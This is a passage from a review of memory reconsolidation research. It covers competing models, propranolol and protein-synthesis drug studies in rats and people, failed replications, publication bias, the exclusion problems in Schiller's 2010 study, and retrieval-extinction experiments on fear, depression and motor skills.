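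In the last row of the table, the tone comes with the usual shock, so nothing surprising has happened and the old cause is almost certainly active. Under the drug rule, the drug should therefore cause the most amnesia in this case. Yet Osan and colleagues cite experiments in which amnesic drugs had no effect after a reminder that contained nothing new. The rule depends on how active a memory is, but not on whether anything has destabilized it.

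The simplified example also wrongly predicts how longer reminders affect strong memories. Each further tone without a shock makes the old cause less likely, so a longer reminder should protect a strong memory from the drug. In Suzuki's mice, it made the memory more vulnerable. The full model may do better because it lets the old link weaken between tones, which makes the next missing shock less surprising. The network model reproduces this result without any addition.

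An experiment on reward learning is more direct evidence against the latent-cause account. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, was followed by sugar water half the time. They then played A without sugar until the mice stopped licking in anticipation. In one group, they extinguished the response to B immediately afterwards. When the sugar returned, these mice relearned A within a few trials, so their old memory had survived.

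Another group of mice had five days of the same extinction with A, then several days of hearing only B, still followed by sugar half the time, and finally extinction of B. Latent-cause models predict that the memory of A should survive here too, because the mice would already have attributed the unrewarded tones to a new cause before the sessions with B began. But the mice relearned A significantly more slowly than B. Jeong and colleagues propose that the brain stores how often A came before sugar, and that each delivery of sugar without A weakens this record. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an animal's inference during extinction determines whether the old memory survives, although fear learning may follow different rules from reward learning.

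### Moderate and strong activation

Sinclair and Barense discuss a simpler proposal, the nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis, which leaves out causes and expectations. What matters is how strongly a reminder activates the memory. Weak activation has no effect, moderate activation weakens the connections that store the memory, and strong activation strengthens them. The hypothesis specifies the shape of this relationship and not an exact formula. A simple equation with the right shape is

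Δw = a²(a − θ),

where a is the level of activation and θ is the level at which weakening turns into strengthening. If θ is 0.6, an activation of 0.1 changes the connection by only −0.005, an activation of 0.4 changes it by −0.032, and an activation of 0.9 changes it by +0.243.

Some experiments with incomplete reminders fit this pattern. People learned pairs of nonsense words and later saw one word of each pair as a cue. The memory was disrupted when experimenters stopped the trial before the person could give the other word, but not when the trial was completed. The hypothesis can explain this difference if a cue alone activates the missing word moderately and giving the answer activates it strongly.

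A related experiment with images and words is harder to explain. Incomplete reminders improved people's memory 15 days later when no interfering material followed them. If moderate activation weakens connections by itself, their memory should have got worse. The reminders could have caused strong activation instead, but unless someone measures the activation, this kind of explanation can fit any result. Sinclair and Barense note that few studies have varied expectation, surprise and reactivation in graded steps, which a proper test would require.

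### Whether the theory can fail

The same worry applies to boundary conditions in general. Treanor and colleagues report that numerous laboratories failed to reproduce the disruption of reconsolidation with similar methods, and that these failures led researchers to identify the boundary conditions. A defender of the theory can say that the memory in a failed experiment was too old or too strong, or that the reminder was too short, too long or too predictable. Nobody knows exactly where these limits lie in a new experiment, so at least one of these explanations will nearly always be available, and a theory that can explain away every failure this way makes no risky predictions.

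Some of the limits are also inconsistent with each other. In several studies, a reminder in a different place from the original training failed to make the memory changeable, yet Nader's rats heard the tone in a different chamber and still lost their fear after anisomycin. Treanor and colleagues suggest that drugs may work where behavioural treatments do not, or that memories of tones may differ from memories of places. Either could be true, but each is another exception that researchers proposed only after seeing the results.

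The objection is convincing when someone explains a single failed study afterwards. Gershman's team, for example, attributed one failure of retrieval-extinction to the use of very different rooms, but acknowledged that the experiment had not varied how similar the rooms were. The objection is much less convincing when experimenters vary the condition themselves. In Alfei's rats, midazolam worked after a two-minute reminder if the original shock had come at one minute but not if it had come at five, a difference that an ineffective drug could not produce. Other laboratories still need to find the same limits before anyone can use them to excuse a failure elsewhere.

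Defenders of reconsolidation reply that researchers can settle individual cases by measuring markers of destabilization separately from the amnesia. Suppose a reminder and a drug fail to cause amnesia. If the reminder did not trigger the protein breakdown that destabilization is thought to need, the memory probably stayed stable, and the boundary condition is a fair explanation. If the breakdown did occur, and the drug blocked protein synthesis in the right cells at the right time, the theory's prediction of amnesia was wrong.

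Some evidence suggests that suitable markers exist. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation* (2014), experimenters reminded mice of a place where they had received a shock. Blocking either protein breakdown or calcineurin in the amygdala stopped a protein-synthesis inhibitor from causing amnesia, which is the expected result if destabilization requires both. Calcineurin is a poor marker on its own because it also increases during extinction. Protein breakdown may be more useful. It is Osan and colleagues' leading candidate for the process behind mismatch-induced degradation, and they predict that this process will be more active after reminders that destabilize a memory than after reminders long enough to start extinction. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to choose the marker in advance and measure it in both failed and successful experiments.

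## Giving a drug after the reminder

Drugs such as anisomycin would be severely toxic to people at the doses that cause amnesia in rats, so most experiments on human memory have used propranolol instead. According to *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, a dose similar to the one that worked in rats is safe for people. In the first human studies, one pill taken around the time of one reminder seemed to remove a learned fear. Many later attempts to repeat this in people, rats and mice have failed, including some by the laboratory that first reported it.

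### Propranolol and the startle response

Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet published the first result in 2009. Their three-day procedure was much like the one for rats. On the first day, volunteers learned that one picture usually came before a mild electric shock and another never did. The next day, they took propranolol or a placebo and saw the picture linked to the shock once, without a shock. On the third day, the experimenters tested the volunteers' fear, then gave a few unexpected shocks to see whether the fear would return.

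The main measure was the startle reflex. Electrodes below the eye recorded how strongly each person blinked at a sudden loud noise. People blink harder when they are afraid, so the experimenters compared blinks during the shock picture with blinks during the safe one.

Propranolol reduced this response a day later and prevented it from returning, as *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* describes. The drug had no such effect on volunteers who took it without seeing the picture. Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt (2017), in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, add that the drug weakened the emotional response but left factual knowledge intact. The volunteers could still say which picture came before the shock, so even complete success with this method removes only part of what a person has learned.

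Propranolol also slows the heart, which might make people feel calmer and less easily startled. *Pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear is time and sleep dependent* (Kindt and Soeter, 2018) tested this by comparing propranolol with nadolol, a similar drug that enters the brain much less easily. Fifteen people took 40 mg of propranolol an hour before the reminder. Another fifteen took 40 mg of nadolol three hours before, because it acts more slowly. The two drugs had similar effects on heart rate and blood pressure. A week later, fear of the picture had fallen sharply in the propranolol group and had risen somewhat in the nadolol group, so propranolol seems to reduce fear by acting on the brain.

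In a second experiment, 20 people learned to fear two pictures, a spider and a gun, then saw only one of them again as a reminder. Ten took propranolol one hour later and ten took it two hours later. Only the people who took it after one hour lost their fear, and they lost it only for the reminder picture. Unexpected shocks then revived the fear of the other picture but not of the reminder picture. If the drug had simply made people calmer, it should have reduced their fear of both pictures.

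Kindt and Soeter used another 20 volunteers to test how quickly the amnesia appears. If propranolol disrupts reconsolidation, fear should last for some hours and then disappear, as it did in rats given anisomycin. All the volunteers took the drug after a reminder and had their first test 12 hours later, either on the same day or after a night's sleep. Those who had slept showed no fear of the picture they had been reminded of, while those tested on the same day were still afraid of it. By the next morning, their fear was gone too.

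Kindt and Soeter conclude that sleep is necessary to complete the change. They consider another explanation, that propranolol was still active overnight in the sleep group and interfered with something that happens during sleep. They reply that the other group took the pill in the morning and also lost its fear overnight, when the drug was no longer active. This argument is good but not decisive, because propranolol has a half-life of about five hours, so roughly a fifth of the dose would remain after twelve hours. The evidence for a role of sleep is also thin because each group had only about ten people, none of them took a placebo, and nobody recorded how they slept.

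### Failed replications in people

By then, Kindt's laboratory had failed to repeat its own result. In *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) tested the procedure again in 44 people and found that propranolol did not reduce their fear.

Thome, Koppe and colleagues believed their 2016 study, *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, was the first attempt by an independent group. They taught 80 women to fear pictures of a spider and a snake, and the next day showed each woman one of the pictures again. Five minutes later, 20 women took 40 mg of propranolol and 20 took a placebo. The rest had one of two psychological treatments, neither of which worked.

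Without the placebo group, the team could easily have mistaken the propranolol group's results for amnesia. On the third day, the women given propranolol startled more at the picture they had not seen again than at the reminded one, and no more at the reminded one than at a harmless picture of a mug. But the placebo group responded to the reminded picture in much the same way. The difference between the two pictures in the propranolol group came from an unusually strong response to the one they had not seen again.

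The original finding could be defended in two ways. Blood pressure and heart rate fell no more after propranolol than after the placebo, so the drug may have had too little effect on the body, and perhaps on the brain. The women's fear had also spread to the mug, which left little room for a treatment to reduce the difference between the pictures. A third defence, that the reminder was not surprising enough, is less convincing because the women's ratings show that they expected a shock when they saw it.

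The 2017 experiment by Schroyens and colleagues, which also came partly from Kindt's laboratory, tested whether the reminder has to appear in the original setting. Thirty-nine volunteers saw the fear pictures against a photograph of a living room or a garden, and the reminder came with either the same background or the other one. All then took 40 mg of propranolol. The researchers expected amnesia only with the original background, but neither group lost its fear. The same experimenter had found no effect in pilot studies with 51 people, which the laboratory did not publish separately.

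Schroyens and colleagues point out that the procedure closely matched at least 11 successful studies from the laboratory, so the usual boundary conditions do not readily explain the failure. They did find a problem with the learning, since the startle response to the fear pictures barely grew on the first day and hardly declined during extinction on the third. A poorly formed memory may be a bad test of reconsolidation. However, propranolol also did not appear to help the 11 volunteers who had learned the fear well, though they were too few for a statistical test.

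In the largest of these attempts, *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) repeated a 2014 experiment from the same Amsterdam laboratory that had supported an upper and a lower limit on prediction error. In both experiments, a shock followed every second appearance of the fear picture. Someone who has learned this pattern should not be surprised if the next day's first picture comes without a shock, but should be surprised if the second does too. In 2014, propranolol removed the fear after two pictures without shocks, but not after one or four.

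Stemerding's team registered its plan in advance and tested 91 people, about 30 in each group. The team used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can measure the evidence that there is no effect. On the first trial of the third day, the data were about ten times as probable if the three groups did not differ as if they did. After three unexpected shocks, fear returned in all three groups, again with no sign of a difference.

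This is weaker evidence against the 2014 result than it appears. On that first trial, none of the groups startled more at the fear picture than at the safe one, because the response to the safe picture had risen. The two groups that were supposed to stay afraid were therefore not a proper comparison. The experiment also had no placebo group. Still, the response to the fear picture had not fallen in the group that should have lost its fear, so propranolol is unlikely to have worked.

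Stemerding and colleagues offer several reasons why the memory might have stayed stable. They had replaced the spider and gun with coloured patterns, and had told the volunteers that the shock would come on every other trial. With such a clear rule, a missing shock might have led people to infer a new latent cause, which would have left the old memory stable. The volunteers' expectations of a shock also did not fall after the reminder, which suggests that the reminder had not surprised them. But the 13 people in the two-picture group whose expectations did fall were no less afraid than the others. The researchers acknowledge that they can only speculate, because they had no independent sign of destabilization.

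The later results are mixed. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports success in people when the reminder was the unpleasant outcome itself rather than the picture that predicted it. The human evidence as a whole is hard to interpret because many of the failed studies also had weak learning or poor extinction. Those problems might explain why propranolol did not work, or they might only reflect noise in the startle measure, in which case small studies could produce false successes as well as false failures.

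### Four drugs in rats

Experiments on rats avoid some of these difficulties. Rats reliably learn to fear a tone, and experimenters can give them larger doses and stronger drugs. Luyten and colleagues expected to reproduce the amnesia without much trouble and then study how it works. In seven experiments, they played rats a tone that had been paired with a shock, injected a drug around the time of this reminder, and tested the rats' fear later. One experiment exactly repeated a well-known study by Dębiec and LeDoux in which propranolol had worked.

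| Drug | Dose per kg of body weight | Rats given the drug / comparison rats | Bayes factor against amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol (four experiments) | 10 mg | 8/8, 8/8, 8/6, 5/7 | 2.5, 2.4, 3.5, 1.1 |
| Rapamycin | 20 mg | 8/8 | 4.6 |
| Rapamycin | 40 mg | 8/8 | 3.1 |
| Anisomycin | 150 mg | 10/12 | 1.8 |
| Cycloheximide | 1.5 mg | 14/12 | 4.8 |

Rapamycin and cycloheximide, like anisomycin, interfere with protein synthesis. A Bayes factor of 1 would favour neither hypothesis, so most of the individual experiments are only weak evidence against amnesia. Together they are much stronger evidence, with a combined Bayes factor of 9.93, which means the results were about ten times as probable if the drugs had no amnesic effect as if they had one.

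The team also checked that the drugs were active. Rats given rapamycin, anisomycin or cycloheximide gained less weight than the others. In a test with eight rats per group, propranolol did not significantly reduce freezing while it was in the body, but it did in a later experiment with 55 rats. Cycloheximide given after extinction seemed to stop the rats from remembering that the tone was now safe, though each group had only six rats.

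One of these checks gave the opposite of the expected result. The researchers gave 12 rats cycloheximide straight after the original training, which should have stopped the new fear memory from consolidating, but the next day these rats froze more than untreated rats. If this dose of cycloheximide can't disrupt a new fear memory, its failure to disrupt one after a reminder is poor evidence against reconsolidation. The problem does not affect the experiments with propranolol and rapamycin, which make up most of the series.

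Reviewers raised further objections to *Rats remember*, the preprint of the study. A drug injected into the body takes time to reach the amygdala and may reach it at a lower concentration than a drug infused there. Drugs that block protein synthesis also make rats ill, and the stress of illness might have strengthened the memory enough to cancel out the amnesia. Rats that have had brain surgery, like those in the original anisomycin experiment, may learn less well than healthy rats and so form memories that are easier to disrupt.

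Luyten's team accepted that its results do not apply to drugs infused directly into the brain. But it replied that the other objections concern only the experiment with anisomycin and cycloheximide, because earlier studies had reported amnesia in healthy rats after ordinary injections of propranolol or rapamycin. In one experiment the team had also injected propranolol five to eight minutes before the reminder, to give the drug time to act. These replies are convincing. They do not refute the amygdala experiment, but they undermine the case for treating patients, who would have to take a pill.

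### The same experiment in different hands

The Leuven researchers had similar trouble with midazolam, the sedative that Alfei used to show how a reminder's length matters. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2021) summarizes seven attempts to copy published midazolam experiments as exactly as possible, including one of Alfei's. The rats received a shock in a chamber, spent two to five minutes there the next day, and then had an injection of midazolam (1.5 or 3 mg/kg) or salt water. For some of the attempts, the team included an experimenter from the original research.

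| Experimenter | Laboratory | Rats in each experiment | Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original research | Original | 20 and 19 | Yes, both times |
| From the original research | Different | 12 and 15 | No |
| New | Original | 16 | No |
| New | Different | 12 and 12 | No |

Midazolam worked only when the original experimenter used the original laboratory. Six of the seven experiments had at least an 87% chance of detecting the smallest effect in the studies they copied, so small samples are not a good explanation for the failures. The choice of reminder isn't either, since the team used the published ones. Something about how a particular person handles the rats in a particular place may matter, but nobody has identified it. The experimenter's expectations may also have contributed to the successes, though the results do not show this.

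Across the team's 27 midazolam comparisons, with 324 rats, the average effect was practically zero, at 0.04 standard deviations. Of the 33 comparable results published by other groups, 20 were larger than two standard deviations. This makes Alfei's evidence for boundary conditions less secure than it seemed, because that evidence depends on an effect that only some researchers can obtain, though it does not prove that the published results are wrong.

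### Looking for destabilization in failed experiments

Defenders of reconsolidation can blame these failures on memories that stayed stable, and two groups have checked this with molecular markers of destabilization.

In *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice*, Cox, Faliagkas and colleagues (2022) began with a standard procedure. Mice received one shock in a chamber, returned to it for three minutes the next day, and were then injected with 10 mg/kg of propranolol. When this did not reduce their fear, the researchers tried a stronger shock, a more dilute injection, testing in the dark phase when mice are active, a tone before the shock, and three shocks instead of one. At best they saw small and inconsistent effects. Anisomycin at 150 mg/kg did not cause amnesia either. Leaving out the mice that had learned little fear did not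 change the results.

The team then measured GluA2, a component of the AMPA receptors that synapses are thought to exchange when a memory destabilizes. They took the measurements in the hippocampus an hour after the reminder, in mice that had received no shock, a weak shock or a stronger one. The reminder had not changed the amount of GluA2 at the synapses. Cox and colleagues conclude that the memories probably never became unstable, even though similar training had produced changeable memories in a team member's earlier work.

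*Lack of Effect of Propranolol on the Reconsolidation of Conditioned Fear Memory* reports a similar outcome from Cambridge. The researchers could not reproduce the effect of propranolol on rats' fear of a tone, so they made the reminder more surprising, again without success. They then measured Shank, a protein on the receiving side of synapses, in the basolateral amygdala. Cells break down Shank when a memory destabilizes, but its level had not changed.

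If the markers are reliable, this defence holds for both sets of experiments. But neither group had a successful experiment of its own for comparison, so it is hard to rule out that the measurement was too insensitive. Even if the defence is right, it doesn't explain why experienced researchers could not destabilize a memory with reminders that were supposed to do so, even when they deliberately varied them.

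### Missing negative results

Before these studies appeared, researchers had published hardly any failures in rodents. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues suspected that others had obtained negative results but not published them. They tested this in a registered report, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers know the results.

They looked for experiments in which rats or mice learned to fear a place and received anisomycin, midazolam, propranolol or MK-801 around the time of a reminder. Two researchers who did not know the results chose the experiments in which theory predicted amnesia. For example, the memory had to be less than a week old, and the reminder less than twice as long as the training session. This left 95 comparisons from 52 papers, with 1,896 animals.

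For each comparison, the team calculated the difference in fear, in standard deviations, between treated and untreated animals, and the standard error of that difference, which is larger in smaller experiments. If researchers publish everything, the results of small experiments should scatter widely on both sides of the average and those of large ones should lie close to it, forming a symmetrical funnel on a graph. If they publish only significant results, one side of the funnel is missing.

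The reason is that small experiments need large effects to reach significance. With eight animals in each group, the standard error is about 0.5, so the difference has to be about one standard deviation. With 32 in each group, the standard error is about 0.25 and half a standard deviation is enough. Selective publication therefore makes small experiments appear to have larger effects. Egger's test checks for this by fitting a line,

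effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error,

where b₁ should be close to zero if there is no bias. In the published experiments it was clearly above zero (p < 0.001), even after the team allowed for differences between drugs and between research groups. The gap in the funnel was in the region of non-significant results, as selective publication would predict.

Something other than bias could also cause the asymmetry. A laboratory that regularly gets large effects may choose to use fewer animals, which would link small experiments to large effects. The asymmetry was strongest for midazolam. For anisomycin and propranolol, it was no longer significant once the team compared experiments only within the same research group, and MK-801 showed none.

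The unpublished data are more direct evidence. The team wrote to the researchers behind the published experiments and advertised for others, and received 12 unpublished comparisons that met its criteria. About 20% of the unpublished experiments showed significant amnesia, compared with about 80% of the published ones. This small sample may not be representative. But three groups said they had more unpublished studies, which they chose not to share, and the team received less than half of the data it had heard about.

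Another unpublished series, which used a drug outside the main analysis, avoids the weakness in Luyten's cycloheximide experiment. An undergraduate's report described a dose of cycloheximide that affected memory when given straight after training. The same dose had no effect when given after a reminder in four experiments with different shocks and reminder lengths.

Schroyens and her colleagues conclude that the amnesia is far less robust than it appears from the published record, and that no current theory can predict when it will occur. They do not claim that the effect is unreal, and they did not try to calculate how large it would be without the bias.

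### Trials with patients

Clinical researchers began testing propranolol before most of these problems were known. In an early study, Alain Brunet's team asked people to recall a traumatic event they had experienced, then gave them propranolol or a placebo. A week later, those who had taken propranolol had weaker heart-rate and skin responses while imagining the event from a personal script, according to *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation*. Later studies also found improvement, but all the participants knew they were taking the drug, so hope or repeated recall might have helped. Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping memory at scale* that randomized trials in post-traumatic stress disorder have had mixed results.

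The most impressive result came from people afraid of spiders. *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs* describes how Soeter and Kindt exposed them to a live tarantula and then gave them propranolol. Afterwards they could touch or even hold a spider, and they still could a year later. People who saw the tarantula but took a placebo did not improve, nor did people who took propranolol without seeing it. Elsey and Kindt later ran a double-blind trial with 36 people who feared spiders, and the placebo group tended to do better than the propranolol group.

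*Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies* combined the drug trials for phobias and trauma and found an average benefit of 0.71 standard deviations, which would be worthwhile for patients. But Soeter and Kindt's study of spider fear contributed a disproportionate share of that average, which makes the later trial's disappointing result especially important.

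Defenders can point out that patients are harder to treat than volunteers with a day-old fear. Cox and colleagues note that patients' memories differ greatly in strength and age, and that clinicians have no way to measure how long a reminder each patient needs. Sierra and colleagues argue that a fear memory depends on a network of many brain regions, so when a drug disrupts one, the others can compensate. This might explain why an old trauma resists treatment, but not why the same drug fails in rats with a fear learned the day before. Schroyens and colleagues explain the mixed trials more simply, arguing that the laboratory effect was never as dependable as clinicians had been led to believe.

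## Teaching something new after the reminder

A drug can weaken a reactivated memory but cannot replace it, whereas new learning might. If people see a picture they have learned to associate with a shock, once as a reminder and then many times without the shock, learning that it is safe could change the old memory instead of forming a second one. This is closer to editing a neural network than drug treatment is, because developers also make the change through learning, and the training material determines what the network does afterwards. The main risk is also similar, since new learning may only suppress the old response, as ordinary extinction does.

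### Extinction after a single reminder

In retrieval-extinction, extinction training follows shortly after a single reminder. Marie Monfils, Joseph LeDoux and colleagues introduced the procedure in rats in 2009. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* describes the hypothesis that extinction during the reconsolidation window updates the original memory, so that the tone no longer signals danger.

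Schaeffer (2021), in *Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries*, summarizes the experiments, in which rats first heard three tones paired with shocks. Starting the next day, they all heard 19 tones without shocks, so every rat received the same amount of extinction training. One group heard the tones in a single series. For the other groups, the experimenters paused after the first tone for ten minutes, one hour, six hours or 24 hours.

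Fear did not return over the following month in rats that had a pause of ten minutes or one hour, but it returned in the other three groups. The groups with longer pauses are controls because they also had a separate reminder, but their extinction came after the reconsolidation window. A one-hour pause also prevented renewal and reinstatement.

The team then conditioned some of the rats again with five more pairings of tone and shock. Rats that had the one-hour pause learned less fear than rats that had ordinary extinction or rats that had never learned to fear the tone. If the procedure had only erased the fear memory, the rats that had the pause should have learned as well as those that had never learned the fear. Something from the earlier training, possibly the memory of extinction, apparently limited the new fear.

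Other laboratories have had mixed results with animals. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes an experiment on mice that had learned to fear a chamber 29 days earlier. Extinction an hour after a three-minute reminder reduced their fear no more than ordinary extinction did.

### The first experiment in people

In 2010, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported a similar effect in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*. They showed 65 volunteers a blue square and a yellow square, and paired one of the squares with a mild shock to the wrist on 38% of its appearances. They measured fear by skin conductance.

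The next day, 20 people saw the shock square once without a shock, watched a television show for ten minutes and then had extinction training. Another 23 waited six hours between the reminder and extinction, and 22 had extinction without a reminder. On the third day, fear returned in the last two groups but not in the people who had waited ten minutes.

About a year later, the researchers gave some of the volunteers four shocks without the squares and tested them again. Fear returned in 11 people from the two comparison groups but not in eight from the ten-minute group. With so few people, the difference was barely significant, even on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction.

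In a second experiment, 18 people learned to fear two squares, were reminded of only one, and then had extinction training with both. Unexpected shocks the next day revived their fear of the square they had not been reminded of, but not their fear of the other. This suggested that the method could change one memory without affecting another from the same training session.

The first picture in ordinary extinction is also a reminder, so it is not obvious why the method should work. The two procedures differ mainly in the pause after the reminder. Schiller and colleagues suggested that the timing might matter, or that the brain might treat an isolated reminder differently from a continuous series. In the latent-cause model, the pause also matters because the old link can keep weakening between trials.

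### Exclusions in the original study

In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, a Belgian team (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) repeated the first experiment as a registered report. They planned to analyse 124 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of average size for such experiments. The same two groups in the original study had 42 people in total.

Experimenters often exclude people who never learned the fear, or whose fear did not decline during extinction, because testing them for a return of fear makes little sense. Schiller's paper gave a rule for these exclusions and reported excluding 8% of volunteers. Chalkia's team found that the same rule would have excluded about three-quarters of its first 35 volunteers.

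McIntosh and Chambers (2020) explain the discrepancy in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, an editorial in the journal that published the replication. The 8% included only people who had completed all three days. Schiller told the journal that the original team had excluded about half the people who enrolled, based on "a judgment call" after seeing results from the first or second day. Schiller and a senior colleague, Elizabeth Phelps, then tried to write down the rule they had followed. Their best attempt was a list of 11 conditions that matched 93% of the original decisions. They published a correction in 2018.

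Excluding people who did not learn is reasonable when a fixed rule decides who they are. Without one, researchers can unintentionally favour the result they expect, especially if they know which group each person is in.

Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) obtained the original data and analysed them in seven ways. With the original exclusions, they could reproduce most of the published results of the first experiment. But when they applied any exclusion rule consistently, or excluded nobody, fear returned to a similar degree whether or not people had received a reminder before extinction. They did not have data for everyone excluded from the second experiment, but even in the original 18 people they could not confirm the reported difference.

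Chalkia and colleagues used the corrected criteria in their own experiment. They recruited 246 people to reach 124, because 97 failed the criteria for learning or extinction and 25 dropped out or had to leave for other reasons. On the third day, fear returned in both groups. On a scale where 1 is roughly a person's response to the shock itself, it rose by 0.21 after retrieval-extinction and by 0.16 after ordinary extinction, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.35). Four unexpected shocks then raised it by 0.22 and 0.21, respectively.

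Researchers have also repeated the second experiment. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* reports no benefit from the reminder. The original team had excluded about 75% of its volunteers, but the new experimenters at first excluded nobody. When they applied the corrected criteria, which left about 50 people for the pupil-size analysis, they again found no difference between the reminded cue and the other one.

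McIntosh and Chambers conclude that Schiller's study should no longer count as evidence. This seems right, since the study's result depended on undocumented choices and did not appear in a much larger sample. The rat experiments do not have this problem, and other human studies need to be assessed separately.

### The wider evidence on fear

Before the replication, the human evidence looked moderately favourable. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto, cited by Chalkia and colleagues, found that retrieval-extinction reduced the spontaneous recovery of fear in people by about half a standard deviation more than ordinary extinction did. It had no significant advantage for fear memories in animals, which is odd because the method came from work on rats.

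The human estimate may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, although a standard correction for publication bias did not change the estimate. The analysis also came out before anyone knew about the exclusions in Schiller's study. McIntosh and Chambers add that some researchers abandoned similar experiments because they had to exclude so many people, and a meta-analysis of published results would miss those attempts.

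Counts of successes and failures depend heavily on which studies they include. Chalkia and colleagues list 12 other human studies that found a benefit, two of them from the original laboratory, and 10 that did not. In their 2026 review of spontaneous recovery, Anderson and colleagues cite two successful replications and seven failures. Their review includes only studies of adults that tested fear after a delay and without a change of place, so it leaves out some of the evidence. They also warn that results may be less replicable because researchers can calculate the return of fear in several ways.

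*Are fear memories erasable?* (Golkar, Bellander and colleagues, 2012) reported two of the method's early failures. Both experiments used a reminder ten minutes before extinction, one with cues that people readily learn to fear and the other with neutral cues. Unexpected shocks revived the fear in both, so the failures are hard to attribute to the kind of cue.

The most interesting recent positive result comes from Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*. They first tested 57 people only 30 minutes after extinction. Fear had returned in those who had ordinary extinction but not in those who had a reminder before extinction. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

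The team then taught 79 people to fear two cues, reminded them of one, and extinguished the fear of both. Separate groups had their final test after 30 minutes, six hours or 24 hours.

| Time after extinction | Fear of the reminded cue | Fear of the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Did not return | Did not return |
| 6 hours | Returned | Returned |
| 24 hours | Did not return | Returned |

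Only the result at 24 hours resembles disrupted reconsolidation. Anisomycin took more than four hours to reduce rats' fear, so an effect at 30 minutes is probably too early to have the same cause. The early effect also spread to a cue that the volunteers had not seen as a reminder. People who reported better control over unwanted thoughts showed less return of fear at 30 minutes. In a third experiment, with 75 people, the early effect required both a reminder and normal activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in cognitive control. Ni and colleagues therefore propose that the reminder starts two processes, a brief one that depends on cognitive control and a slower one that may be reconsolidation.

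Rats have shown a similar delay. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* reports that rats were still afraid 3.25 hours after retrieval-extinction, whereas rats given ordinary extinction showed little fear. This is hard to explain if retrieval-extinction just makes extinction stronger from the start.

The 24-hour difference in Ni's study was large and statistically clear (p < 0.001), and it remained when the researchers included people who had not learned the fear well. But the study tested only 26 people, with different people in each test, so nobody has shown fear disappearing, returning and disappearing again in the same person. Schiller was one of the researchers, so the study is not a fully independent confirmation. Another laboratory has good reason to repeat the experiment, but the result does not outweigh the larger failed replication by Chalkia's team.

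Some researchers hope to use the same approach for depression, which often returns after successful treatment. Forster, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 people in a registered report, *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*. On the first day, they made the volunteers feel helpless by giving them anagrams, mostly with too little time to solve them. The next day, one group succeeded at arithmetic problems throughout, a second failed at first and then succeeded, and a third kept failing. The second group's early failures served as the reminder.

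When the groups tried anagrams again on the third day, they did not differ reliably in behaviour, reported feelings or brain activity. The researchers had used arithmetic on the second day because new anagrams might have reminded every group of the earlier failure. But arithmetic may have been too different from anagrams to reactivate the memory of them. A day of frustrating puzzles is also a limited model of depression, so the result is weak evidence about patients.

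### Finger sequences

The evidence that new learning can disrupt a reactivated finger-tapping skill comes mainly from a 2003 study by Matthew Walker's team, which *Fighting against fear* (Elsey, 2020) describes. People learned to tap a sequence and normally became more accurate after a night's sleep. Learning a second sequence soon after the first interfered with this improvement, but learning it six hours later did not.

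The next day, other people briefly practised the first sequence and then learned a second one. They could still perform the first sequence accurately soon afterwards, but were less accurate after another night's sleep. People who learned the second sequence without practising the first again did not lose accuracy. The delay closely matches that seen in rats given anisomycin, which made the result some of the best early evidence for reconsolidation in people.

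Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) tried four times to repeat the finding and failed each time. Their volunteers improved overnight, as expected, so the task was producing normal learning. But practising the old sequence before learning a new one did not make volunteers less accurate on the old one the next day. Walker and a colleague replied that the procedures or volunteers might have differed in an important way. Hardwicke's team had checked the time of day and the volunteers' ages, and found that neither was related to the result.

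De Beukelaar and colleagues also reported interference, but their participants tapped the old sequence more slowly, not less accurately, and only on the first trial of the final test. In one experiment, this happened when the new sequence came 20 seconds after the reminder, but not when it came immediately or after 40 or 60 seconds. Elsey points out that a skill that recovers after one trial was probably only briefly inaccessible. The 20-second result could also be a chance finding, since reconsolidation theory predicts a window of hours and doesn't explain such a narrow one.

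After four failed replications, Walker's study is weak evidence that people can overwrite a skill by practising it and then learning another. But Elsey thinks it would be rash to dismiss the study as a false positive.

### Lists of objects and foreign words

Experiments on declarative memory, the memory of facts and events that people can put into words, have had more varied results. In a 2007 experiment by Almut Hupbach's team, people learned a list of objects and later a second list, some of them after a reminder of the first. When they tried to recall the first list, those who had received the reminder mistakenly included more objects from the second than the others did, but they remembered just as many of the original objects.

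Other researchers have found real losses. In experiments by Forcato and colleagues, people who learned new material after a reminder became worse at recalling the original pairs of items but did not mix in new ones. A 2016 meta-analysis supported reconsolidation in declarative memory overall, but it combined these different outcomes. In 2017 another team failed to replicate Hupbach's result.

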